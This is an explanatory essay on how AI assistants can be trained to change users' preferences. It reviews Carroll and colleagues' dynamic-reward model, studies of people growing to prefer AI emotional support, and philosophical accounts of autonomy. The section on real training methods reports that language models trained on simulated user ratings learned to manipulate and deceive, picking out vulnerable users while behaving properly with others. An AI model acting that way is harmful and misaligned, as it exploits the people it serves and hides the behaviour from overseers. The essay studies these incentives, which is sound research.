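The friend with the allotment had to work out his 24 steps in advance. An AI system could find a similar route without anyone planning it. Developers often train these systems by trial and error. The system tries many ways of behaving, and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher score. If changing the user's mind raises the score, the system can learn to do that.

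*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Its opening example is Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. If its developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly, feel no guilt and be truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

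The paper is theoretical. Carroll and colleagues define the model, prove some results about it, and use small invented examples to show that eight plausible goals for an assistant each fail in at least one case.

### A reward function that changes

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts in steps. At each step, the system takes an action that changes the world from its current state to a new one, possibly partly by chance, and a reward function assigns the result a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

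The standard model has one reward function, which never changes. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person's reward function can change, and the system's actions can change it. The model has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, each written θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
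- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person gives to that step when in cognitive state θ.

The assistant's influence on the person enters through T, which covers changes in the person as well as changes in the world.

Two reward functions can assign different rewards to the same step, so someone must decide which function to use before "the highest total reward" can identify a policy. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. They assume that the assistant has complete information about these functions and how its actions change them, so the ambiguity isn't due to missing data. Real systems have much less information.

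A cognitive state includes whatever affects the person's ratings, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. It is therefore broader than a "self" in the savings case, where only the user's preferences changed.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts out with ordinary views. At each step, his assistant can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his old views. By his original preferences, a step with conspiracy content scores −100 and a step without it scores 10. By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, a step with it scores 100 and a step without it scores −100.

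Suppose the assistant maximises real-time reward, meaning that Bob rates each step by the preferences he has when it begins. The original Bob rates the first conspiracy theory, which costs 100. After that the conspiracy theorist does the rating. Over a horizon of H steps, the totals are:

always influencing him = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

never influencing him = 10 × H

With a horizon of two steps, influence scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so the assistant leaves Bob alone. With three steps, influence scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and with ten, the scores are 800 and 100.

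If the original Bob objected more strongly, the assistant would only have to plan further ahead for influencing him to be worthwhile. If he rated the first conspiracy theory at −30,000 and each step lasted a day, influence would still be the better choice for an assistant that planned 335 days ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that Bob's objection should grow with the horizon. But then the conspiracy theorist could raise his ratings too, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

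They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, no element of chance, and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without the change, maximising real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough. The initial loss of reward makes no difference, because a longer horizon spreads it over more steps.

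Most people will side with the original Bob, partly because conspiracy theories are usually false, which the numbers don't reflect. Much of the change in Bob is therefore in his beliefs. If the assistant judged every step by what Bob would want with accurate beliefs, his new enthusiasm might count for little, and nobody would have to choose between two sets of values. Carroll and colleagues mention this possibility, but think that separating people's beliefs from their preferences using only their ratings is very hard in practice. This approach also wouldn't settle the savings case, where the user has acquired no false beliefs.

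### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant could have. In the table, r(θ, t) is the reward that Bob in cognitive state θ gives step t. His state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₕ after the last step. Each sum runs over all steps, and the assistant maximises the sum's expected value. The last column assumes that Bob starts with his original views and that the horizon is three steps.

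| Objective | Formula | Nearest standard | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of r(θₜ, t) | Aggregate | Influence him |
| Final reward | Sum of r(θₕ, t) | Post-change | Influence him |
| Initial reward | Sum of r(θ₀, t) | Pre-change | Leave him alone |
| Natural-shift reward | Sum of P(θₜ = θ if the assistant does nothing) × r(θ, t), over all θ as well as all steps | Pre-change, updated for changes that would have happened anyway | Leave him alone |
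| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which Bob's states are as likely as if the assistant did nothing | Process, in a form that forbids all influence | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Whichever self is present | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | Sum of r(θ*, t), for a state θ* that the designer picks | Objective good, if θ* is an ideal judge | Depends on θ* |
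| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Find a policy that every θ rates at least as high as doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another | Two-sided | Leave him alone |

Final reward, whose rationale is that people judge best in hindsight, gives the assistant even more freedom to influence Bob than real-time reward does. If the assistant turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, the new Bob gives that step 100 in hindsight, while the original Bob would have given 10 to being left alone. The assistant therefore influences him even with a horizon of one step, much as the imaginary hospital could justify any admission by giving patients a drug that makes them approve of it.

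Real-time reward can also favor influence that both selves oppose. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's original self gives 5 to each step in which the assistant does nothing and 0 to each step in which it influences him. His influenced self gives 25 and 20, so both selves prefer that he be left alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 15, but influencing him twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

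Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt real-time reward, since it seems to them that the assistant should respect a judgement that all the person's selves share. Pettigrew would probably draw the opposite conclusion, as he does about the pills and desserts, where he gives more weight to how much you love what you get than to whether you prefer it. But the result again depends on how the two selves' scales compare. If we divide the influenced self's numbers by five, influence scores only 9, against 15 for the alternative.

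They raise another doubt about Pettigrew's averages. The original Bob's −100 may already reflect his judgment of how much it matters that he would be a happy conspiracy theorist. If so, it is unclear why he should also give the happy conspiracy theorist a separate weight.

### The poet, and preferences that get locked in

Under five of the eight objectives, the assistant leaves Bob alone, but each objective can fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from Parfit, of how even initial reward can fail, though it seems the safest because an assistant that ignores every later preference has no obvious reason to create new ones. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

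An assistant that maximises initial reward will push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because that is what he wanted at the start. He will then rate his life at −10 at every step, and the assistant would do the same however low that rating was. So an assistant can serve someone's original preferences and still replace them, if the person can get what he wants only by ceasing to want it.

A defender of the pre-change standard can reply that Derek accepted the unhappiness in advance. That is a fair defence of helping him begin, but a weaker one of encouraging him for years after he has stopped wanting to be a poet.

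Initial reward can also prevent changes that should be allowed to happen. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences. The assistant will then keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts back to his old views and wants it to stop, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences every few months may not help, because he will say he is happy as he is.

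Lock-in can happen without any persuasion. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues imagine a human player who comes to enjoy whichever job she has been doing. She starts out wanting only to deliver finished soups. She could easily add an onion to a pot while crossing the kitchen, which would raise the score, but she would then begin to like handling onions and deliver fewer soups. A robot maximising her initial reward would therefore have an incentive to block her path.

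Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences the person would have had at each step if the assistant had done nothing. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, doing nothing would return him to his old views after one step. The assistant should therefore show him conspiracy theories for one step and then stop. But if it replans at each step, every new plan will begin with another step of conspiracy theories, so it will never stop. Natural-shift reward doesn't help Derek either. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry.

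### Looking one step ahead

Myopic reward counts only the current step, so the assistant gains nothing by accepting a low rating today to get better ratings from a changed Bob tomorrow. It doesn't turn the original Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would rate the first conspiracy theory −100. But if Bob has already become one for some other reason, the assistant keeps him that way.

A myopic assistant could also have led the woman with the allotment friend through the same small steps, without planning them as her friend did or considering where they would lead.

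Short horizons also encourage clickbait. A misleading headline can get a click now but leave the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a horizon of one doesn't account for that later loss, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But with a longer horizon, a system also has time to discover other kinds of influence, such as building an addictive habit.

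A longer horizon can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to influence the person. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influencing the person is worthwhile for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It makes one choice at a time, but each prediction covers the rest of the session. If the site keeps retraining on the results, under idealised conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session.

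### Giving every self a veto

Constrained real-time reward forbids the assistant from changing how the person's preferences develop. That protects Bob and Derek, but it would also prevent an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot from doing much of its job, since people often use these because they want to change.

Carroll and colleagues' other proposal allows some influence. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as high as the assistant doing nothing:

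EUθ(policy) ≥ EUθ(doing nothing), for every θ

Here EUθ is the expected total reward according to the preferences in state θ. Doing nothing always passes, because a policy only has to be at least as good as doing nothing. To avoid doing nothing when something better is available, the assistant must pick a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. This doesn't require comparing the strength of different selves' preferences. The proposal extends the before-and-after approval discussed for nudges to AI systems, and it resembles Dixit and Norman's search for agreement between earlier and later tastes.

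For Bob, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. The original Bob gives three quiet steps a total of 30. Replacing just one of them with a conspiracy theory would lower his total to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80. The earlier self in the savings case would block the agreement in the same way.

The requirement gets stricter as the assistant becomes more persuasive. Suppose Alice and every self she is likely to become would be glad if her assistant recommended more vegetables. If the assistant could also talk her into despising vegetables, the Alice who despised them would get a veto too, even if the assistant had no intention of creating her. If an assistant could talk people into almost anything, the requirement might rule out nearly every action, because some possible self would object to it. That may be a sensible precaution with a very persuasive assistant, but it would also block advice that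 nobody actually objects to.

Even when all the selves agree, the result can be bad for the person. In one example, a man called Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. All his possible selves prefer this to the assistant doing nothing, so it passes. Yet Charlie's rating of his life falls from −1 to −5, because he still misses his target and now worries more about it. Carroll and colleagues call this result hard to assess. The example has the same structure as Unhappy Parent, where both selves preferred the option that left the man worse off by his own later values.

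### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability all compare the assistant's effects with what would have happened, including to the person's preferences, if the assistant had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues also use this inaction baseline to define influence. An assistant influences someone if it changes how likely their preferences are to develop in various ways, whether or not it was trying to. It has an incentive to influence them if every policy that is optimal for its objective does so.

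It is often unclear what counts as doing nothing. For a social media feed, researchers have defined it as showing posts in date order, showing random posts, using another company's feed, or having no social media at all. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

For the savings user, the assistant doing nothing might mean that it refuses to chat in the evenings, or that it chats about anything except money. It might also mean that she talks to another company's assistant instead. If that assistant would have weakened her attachment to control in the same way, then by this definition the first assistant didn't influence her, and the second company could make the same argument about its own assistant.

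The baseline also assumes that what happens without the assistant is a reasonable standard. Suppose Bob's friends send him conspiracy theories every day, and he would become a conspiracy theorist even without the assistant's influence. Natural-shift reward would then score the assistant by the conspiracy theorist's preferences, and under constrained real-time reward the assistant could not talk him out of his new views.

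A bad baseline can also make the test too easy to pass. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The test therefore allows the assistant to push Taylor into either career. Each Taylor would be pleased with the result, so the test doesn't help the assistant choose between the careers, just as Mary's approval couldn't show which health plan suited her.

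### The same numbers for a welcome change

Diana is tired and lying on the sofa, scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has some energy, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. She would then want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she wouldn't want it at the time.

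These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so is the rest of the model. A formula that uses only the model must therefore give the same answer for both. If you think the assistant should leave Bob alone but the trainer should get Diana off the sofa, no such formula can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues' argument requires only that the right answers might differ. They don't insist that the trainer should nudge Diana, since that may be paternalistic.

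One could object that the model leaves out how the two cases differ. Bob has probably picked up false beliefs, and Diana has recovered from being tired. She might even say on a calm day that she wants the trainer to push her. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model could include such facts, but doubt that developers could collect all the relevant ones for an assistant that deals with every part of people's lives. They also suggest letting people rate the change from one set of preferences to another, which their model can't yet represent directly. These ratings would help in Diana's case if her tired and energetic selves agreed about the change.

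Privileged reward avoids the problem by letting the designer pick the right judge for each case, such as the original Bob and the energetic Diana. But the designer then has to decide whose preferences count, which the formula was supposed to settle. Even a well-chosen judge doesn't guarantee that the person will keep that judge's preferences. Derek would still be led into poetry if his ambitious self were the judge.

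### Links to real training methods

Carroll and colleagues link most of the objectives to existing methods or proposals. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer.

| Objective | Similar methods, according to Carroll and colleagues |
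|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Recommender systems that developers train to maximise engagement, such as clicks, over many steps |
| Final reward | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, if each word or part of a word counts as a step |
| Initial reward | Learning a person's preferences once, then training on long simulated conversations |
| Natural-shift reward | Two research proposals from 2022 |
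| Myopic reward | Most recommender systems in use, and reinforcement learning from human feedback if each reply counts as a step |
| Privileged reward | Methods that try to correct people's biases, and proposals to follow an ideal version of the person |

Constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability are their own proposals.

These comparisons are loose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback appears twice because the match depends on what counts as a step. The comparisons also assume the system can identify a person's cognitive state and that people in the same state change in the same ways. Without those assumptions, training mixes ratings from many people in different states. The raters are often paid to judge conversations they took no part in, so training rewards the model directly for winning over the rater and only indirectly for changing the user. Carroll and colleagues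 say flattering and deceptive answers are an expected result.

In 2024 they described a variant in which users rate every reply during ordinary conversations, and said it wasn't known to be common practice. Training a model to maximise its total score from these ratings over whole conversations would resemble real-time reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reported growing interest later that year in training on users' own ratings, such as a thumbs-up, alongside those of paid raters. Williams and Carroll tested such training on language models with simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and to behave properly with everyone else. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*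 (Carroll, 2024) says the experiment started from a model that had already been through safety training. The experiment is good evidence that the incentive can affect what a model learns, but simulated users can't show how often real people's preferences would change.

More recent descriptions of AI training still fit parts of the table. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that developers often either train towards a fixed set of values or personalise an assistant to what it currently infers about the user. Training towards one user's initial preferences resembles initial reward. Constantly updating the target is closer to myopic or real-time reward, depending on how far ahead the system plans. Developers also train models on mathematics and coding problems that a computer program can mark. None of the eight objectives describes that training well, because the score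 doesn't come from anybody's preferences.

What the system measures matters as much as whose preferences it uses. In the savings case, keeping control is worth 6 to the earlier self, and handing it over is worth 5 to both selves. With those numbers, an assistant that maximised her real-time reward would have no reason to change her. But recommender systems usually count clicks instead of measuring how satisfied people are. If the assistant's developers gave it one point for each offer she accepted, it would earn nothing from the earlier self, who declines, and one point from the later self, who accepts. It would then have a reason to change her even though her real-time reward would fall from 6 to 5.

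*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* later extended the model from a single user to a whole population, where recommendations that shape future training data can make people more alike and serve them worse. It also describes incentives to influence users as rewards for acting against their true preferences. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one set of true preferences, or that anyone could find it if she did.

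*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and asks which forms are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know why someone's moral preferences changed before deciding whether a system should follow them. A person's earlier answers may be the better guide if she has since stopped considering all the information in front of her, while her later answers may be better if she has been working out what she thinks.

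## Judging how a preference was changed

Researchers have also begun to study how talking to an AI changes people's preferences outside simulations. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran four studies on whether people would rather discuss personal matters with an AI or a human. In three of them, participants talked to one or the other and then chose again.

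### Confiding in an AI

In one of the studies, a survey with no conversation, 229 participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant, and 75.5 per cent chose the AI. In this and the next two studies, people who chose the AI mainly expected it to be less judgemental than a human. Those who chose a human expected much more emotional support from one.

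In the next two studies, the researchers asked 1,701 people to make the same choice. They then randomly assigned people, regardless of their choice, to text with an AI or another participant for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive, and everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. The analysis covers the 944 people who shared an experience and had a proper conversation.

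Right after the conversations, the researchers asked participants whom they would talk to about their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose the AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The odds of choosing the AI were about 2.8 times as high in the first group. The gap appeared both among people who had originally wanted the AI and among those who had wanted a human.

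Among people who talked to the AI for five minutes, the share choosing it over a human rose by only 2.4 points, from 67.7 per cent. Among those who talked to a human, the share choosing the AI fell from 62.2 to 45.5 per cent. Most of the gap between the two groups after the conversations may therefore come from people who were pleasantly surprised by a human stranger, whom they found much less judgemental than they had expected. The before and after questions were worded slightly differently, and no group went without a conversation, so we can't be sure which partner did more to change people's minds.

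Shi and colleagues ran the fourth study with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both an AI and a human, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

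| Assigned topic | Chose an AI, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The overall changes are small, at 0.12 standard deviations in each direction. After adjusting for first-day answers, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. People in the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day, so getting used to it doesn't explain the difference. But the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed too many sessions. If people who disliked the conversations were more likely to miss them, the table may overstate the shift.

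Nobody knows how long the shift lasted. The short experiments measured the preference within minutes of its forming. The longer study took its last measurement on day 28, just after the daily conversations ended. In both designs, people said whom they would choose, but nobody recorded whom they actually turned to.

### One participant, two verdicts

Suppose Leila, an invented member of the personal group, would have taken a personal problem to a friend on day 1 but would take it to an AI on day 28. On day 28, a company offers her a paid AI companion that remembers her troubles and checks on her every evening. She accepts, though she would have refused on day 1. Her agreement passes the post-change standard but seems to fail the pre-change one.

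Whether it really fails depends on why she changed her mind. Suppose she values a conversation at 10 times the chance that it will leave her feeling supported, plus 2 if it is with a friend. On day 1 she thinks this chance is 60 per cent with a friend and 30 per cent with an AI, so the friend scores 6 + 2 = 8 and the AI scores 3. By day 28 she has learned something that raises her estimate for the AI to 90 per cent, so the AI scores 9 and her original values now favour it too.

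Another participant, Joan, starts with the same numbers. She raises the AI's chance to only 70 per cent, but she also stops caring whether she is talking to a friend. The AI now scores 7 and the friend 6. By her original values the friend would still score higher, 8 to 7, so her agreement fails the pre-change standard even after we allow for what she has learned. Leila and Joan would give the same survey answers.

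The short experiments suggest that many participants were at least partly like Leila. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale than they had expected to. Ratings from people who had originally wanted a human were as high as those that people who had wanted the AI had expected to give. But the rating combined several questions, including whether they felt close to the AI. Someone who comes to feel close to an AI may have learned what it can do, or may have started to want something different from a conversation.

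### Real change and noise

Joan may not have changed. She might have been tired on day 28, or unsure on both days. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how much people's answers vary when the question stays the same. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as their number of dependants and how long they had waited. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

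On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice was difficult, when they took more facts into account and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. So inconsistent answers aren't always due to inattention.

To look for deeper changes, Keswani and colleagues used each person's answers from each session to build a simple model of how that person decided. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 new pairs and corrected for chance:

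model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on half by chance, the stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

Some people's answers to the repeated pairs varied while their models stayed much the same, which looks like noise around a settled view. Others answered the repeated pairs consistently while their models changed. These measures don't fully separate noise from real change, because a model built from 60 noisy answers will differ from one session to the next even if the person hasn't changed. The researchers also divided people into stable and unstable groups at the median, so about half would have counted as unstable however consistent everyone was.

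Two models from the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. This is better evidence of real change, because noise alone would produce the same disagreement after one day as after ten. But the correlation was only −0.12, and growing boredom with the task could also explain it.

Even a real change in preference may not deserve much weight. Many participants came to rely more heavily on whichever fact mattered most to them, and the researchers conclude that choices alone can't show whether this came from reflection or fatigue.

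Noise matters much more for judging Joan than for judging the group's average. Suppose nobody's settled view changes during the month, but everyone misreports it one time in ten. Then 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of people will appear to switch to the AI, and another 9 per cent will appear to switch away from it. The average stays the same, but a company that took the first 9 per cent to have changed their minds would be wrong about all of them. Random errors can't explain why the personal group's average moved while the non-personal group's barely did. Finding out whether Joan has changed would require asking her several times at each end of the month. If her answers vary at both ends, she has no settled preference for either the pre-change or the post-change standard to use.

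### Would she have resisted?

If repeated questions show that Joan really has stopped caring whether she confides in a friend, the process standard applies to how that happened. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman accepts that everyone's values have outside causes and tries to say which values are still the person's own. He points out that hypnosis and subliminal messages change what people prefer without stopping them from acting on their preferences, so a theory that covers only obstacles to action leaves them out.

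The philosopher Alfred Mele quotes Christman's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). A person is autonomous in having a desire if:

1. she didn't resist its development when attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance;
3. her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

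"Minimally rational" is a weak requirement that mainly rules out obvious contradictions among her beliefs and desires. Christman rejects the stricter requirement that she have objectively good reasons for a desire, because her autonomy would then no longer depend on her own judgement.

Joan knew she was talking to an AI about personal matters, but she may not have noticed that she was losing interest in telling her friends. To apply the test, we need to know what she would have done if she had noticed, and none of the four studies asked participants that. Researchers could get closer to an answer by warning half the participants at the start that people who discuss personal matters with an AI tend to become keener to do so. They could then show the warned group their own answers each week. If the shift mostly disappeared in that group, it probably depended on people not noticing it. If it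 persisted, that would be fairly good evidence that participants didn't object.

Even this experiment would leave some doubt about whether Joan should consider each evening's conversation separately or the month as a whole. She may see nothing to resist in any one conversation, like the woman who approved 24 small steps from reading to gardening, but object strongly to the whole month. Considering the whole month seems closer to what Christman means, because his condition is about how the desire developed, which took a month.

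The test also requires a lot of self-knowledge. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that theories of autonomy based on self-reflection seem to require more than most people can achieve. Few people could tell how much an AI's sympathetic replies had affected their view of their friends. But chatbot conversations leave a complete record, which most people don't have when they try to work out how a parent or spouse influenced them.

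### Changes that bypass judgement

Mele looks at whether a change bypassed the person's capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess reasons and revise her values. In his well-known example, a dean wants Beth, an easygoing philosopher, to be more like her driven colleague Ann. The dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now loves working all day, and on reflection she approves of this just as Ann does. But Ann developed her values through years of choices that Beth never made. Examining the two women as they are now would not reveal this difference, so a standard that treats them differently has to consider their past.

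The participants in the AI studies were much more like Ann than like Beth. The researchers didn't deceive them about their partner, and they could think about what it said. But conversations can influence people in several ways. In the month-long study, people were more likely to choose an AI at the end if it had often validated their feelings, with nearly double the odds for each standard deviation increase in validation. When an AI tells Joan that her anger makes sense, she may learn that it has understood her, which is a reason to talk to it again. She may also simply enjoy the approval and return for more without thinking about why. The correlation fits both explanations. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who is warming to an AI tells it more about her feelings, which gives it more to validate.

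A preference can also begin well and go wrong later. According to *Beyond History*, Mele distinguishes autonomy in developing an attitude from autonomy in keeping it and in letting it affect behaviour. Joan might sensibly come to like talking to an AI, then be unable to reconsider because it messages her whenever she stops writing. Christman's three 1991 conditions cover only how a desire developed. Mele reports that Christman later wanted the person to be minimally rational in the present too, and calls this promising.

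Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI safety, applies similar ideas to AI in a series of essays on what she calls the value change problem. Roughly, she thinks a change in someone's values is more legitimate the more that person directs it. She worries about AI systems that cause illegitimate changes and about those that prevent legitimate ones, as an assistant would if it kept people's preferences as they were when it first learned them.

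By this measure, the people who chose their own topics have a better claim to their new preferences than those who followed daily prompts about personal matters. The first group's preference for an AI rose nearly as much (9.5 points, compared with 11.6), although under a tenth of their conversations were mainly about emotional support. But someone who chooses to talk about work on Monday and her sister on Tuesday may not be choosing how a month of these conversations changes what she wants.

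### When must the endorsement be given?

Someone has to decide whether the process was acceptable, even though the process standard was meant to avoid choosing between the earlier and later self. On day 1, Joan might object to any month that will leave her indifferent to confiding in friends. On day 28, she might approve of whatever produced her present outlook. If her opinion of the process simply follows her opinion of the result, the verdict under the process standard will match the view of whichever self we ask.

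Pettigrew raises the same difficulty for theories on which people are autonomous if they would endorse their own preferences on reflection. If the endorsement has to come while they have the preference, an addict may count as autonomous. If it has to come earlier, many people changed by parenthood or illness won't count as autonomous, because they wouldn't have endorsed their present values beforehand. Pettigrew says that he doesn't currently endorse the preferences he would have if he adopted a child, and he offers no solution to the difficulty.

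Christman's 1991 account relies on the person's judgment of the process while it is happening. This excludes a later self who approves only because the change is complete. But over a month, Joan may resist in the first week and stop resisting in the third. Christman's second condition disqualifies her third-week answer if something inhibited her reflection. It's less clear that it disqualifies her answer if the influence left her able to reflect but changed the values she reflects with.

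Christman's later version gives more weight to the later self's judgment. A desire counts as the person's own only if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how she came to have it. Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, treats this attention to a person's history as a major advance on the theories Christman started from. The user in the savings case probably passes this test, because she has reread the early conversations and doesn't mind how they changed her. We don't know whether she passes the 1991 test, because that depends on what she would have thought in the second or third month, and nobody asked her then.

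Mele's approach doesn't need her opinion, because an observer can ask whether the assistant deceived the user, hid its aims or prevented her from thinking, and apply the same rule to everyone. But some people want others to bypass their judgement. A smoker, for example, may ask a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgusting to him. Christman argues more generally that for any process someone might call a threat to autonomy, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. An observer could allow an exception for people who asked in advance, but then the earlier self would be deciding which processes are acceptable. The exception also wouldn't help a company in Joan's case, since agreeing to talk to ChatGPT every day doesn't mean agreeing to care less about one's friends.

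A more promising reply is that people often accept a procedure while disliking its result, as when a voter thinks the wrong candidate won a fair election. Similarly, Joan on day 1 and Joan on day 28 may disagree about AI companions but agree that learning from experience is a good way to change one's mind and that hidden flattery is a bad one. This would apply the two-sided standard to the process instead of the outcome. It might succeed where the original standard fails if people's views about acceptable influence change less than their views about whom to confide in.

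To check this, researchers could describe a method without saying what results it produces. For example, they could ask Joan on both days whether it's acceptable for a company to make an AI more affectionate each time a user confides in it. She wouldn't be told whether such users end up closer to their friends or further from them, so she couldn't approve of the method just because she likes the result. She would still be answering as her earlier or later self, but if both selves gave the same answer, it wouldn't matter which one we asked.

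The reply fails when the process also changes the person's view of which processes are acceptable. If an AI gradually persuaded Joan that flattery is harmless, her later self would approve of the AI's influence, but her earlier self wouldn't. We could then prefer her earlier judgement, because the process hadn't yet affected it. This gives the earlier self some authority over how others may change her, but not over what she may come to want. It doesn't help someone who has been influenced from the beginning, such as a man who has confided in the same AI since he was six, because he has no earlier self that the AI hasn't influenced. Christman notes that conditioning can shape a whole life as coherently as it can a single set of desires.

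### Final approval with limits

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran combine the later self's approval with restrictions on the process. Their proposed system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires her dissatisfaction with what happened to stay below a set limit when she looks back from her final preferences.

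On its own, this constraint has the same circularity as future consent, since a system can pass by changing her until she approves. The other constraints therefore have to prevent that. The most direct is bounded influence, which compares her preferences with what they would have been under a baseline:

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences under the system and her expected preferences under the baseline

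The gaps must not add up to more than a total budget, and no single gap may exceed a maximum. These limits don't depend on her approval, so making her more enthusiastic doesn't raise either limit. This answers the crudest cases, such as the hospital drug that makes patients agree with the staff.

Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum gap to limit how quickly people change, but as written it doesn't, because the gap at any time includes all the change since the start. Suppose that under the baseline Joan would keep valuing confiding in friends at 8, the budget is 100 and the maximum gap is 3. One AI lowers this value by 0.1 a day. On day 31 the gap reaches 3.1, which breaks the limit, although the gaps add up to only 49.6. Another AI lowers the value by 2.9 on the first day and then stops. Its gaps add up to 89.9 by day 31, and none exceeds 3, so it passes. To limit speed, the rule would have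 to restrict how much the gap grows from one day to the next.

A small change can also be enough to produce agreement. In the savings case, the value the user placed on keeping control only had to fall from 6 to just under 5 for them to accept. Any limit on preference change that lets an assistant teach or encourage people would probably allow that too. An influencer who knew which preference mattered could concentrate all the permitted change on it.

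The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline varies, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. For emotional support, the five-minute AI conversations raised the share choosing an AI by 24.6 points compared with a conversation with a human stranger, and by 2.4 points compared with what the same people chose beforehand. The conversations could therefore exceed the limit under the first baseline but stay well within it under the second.

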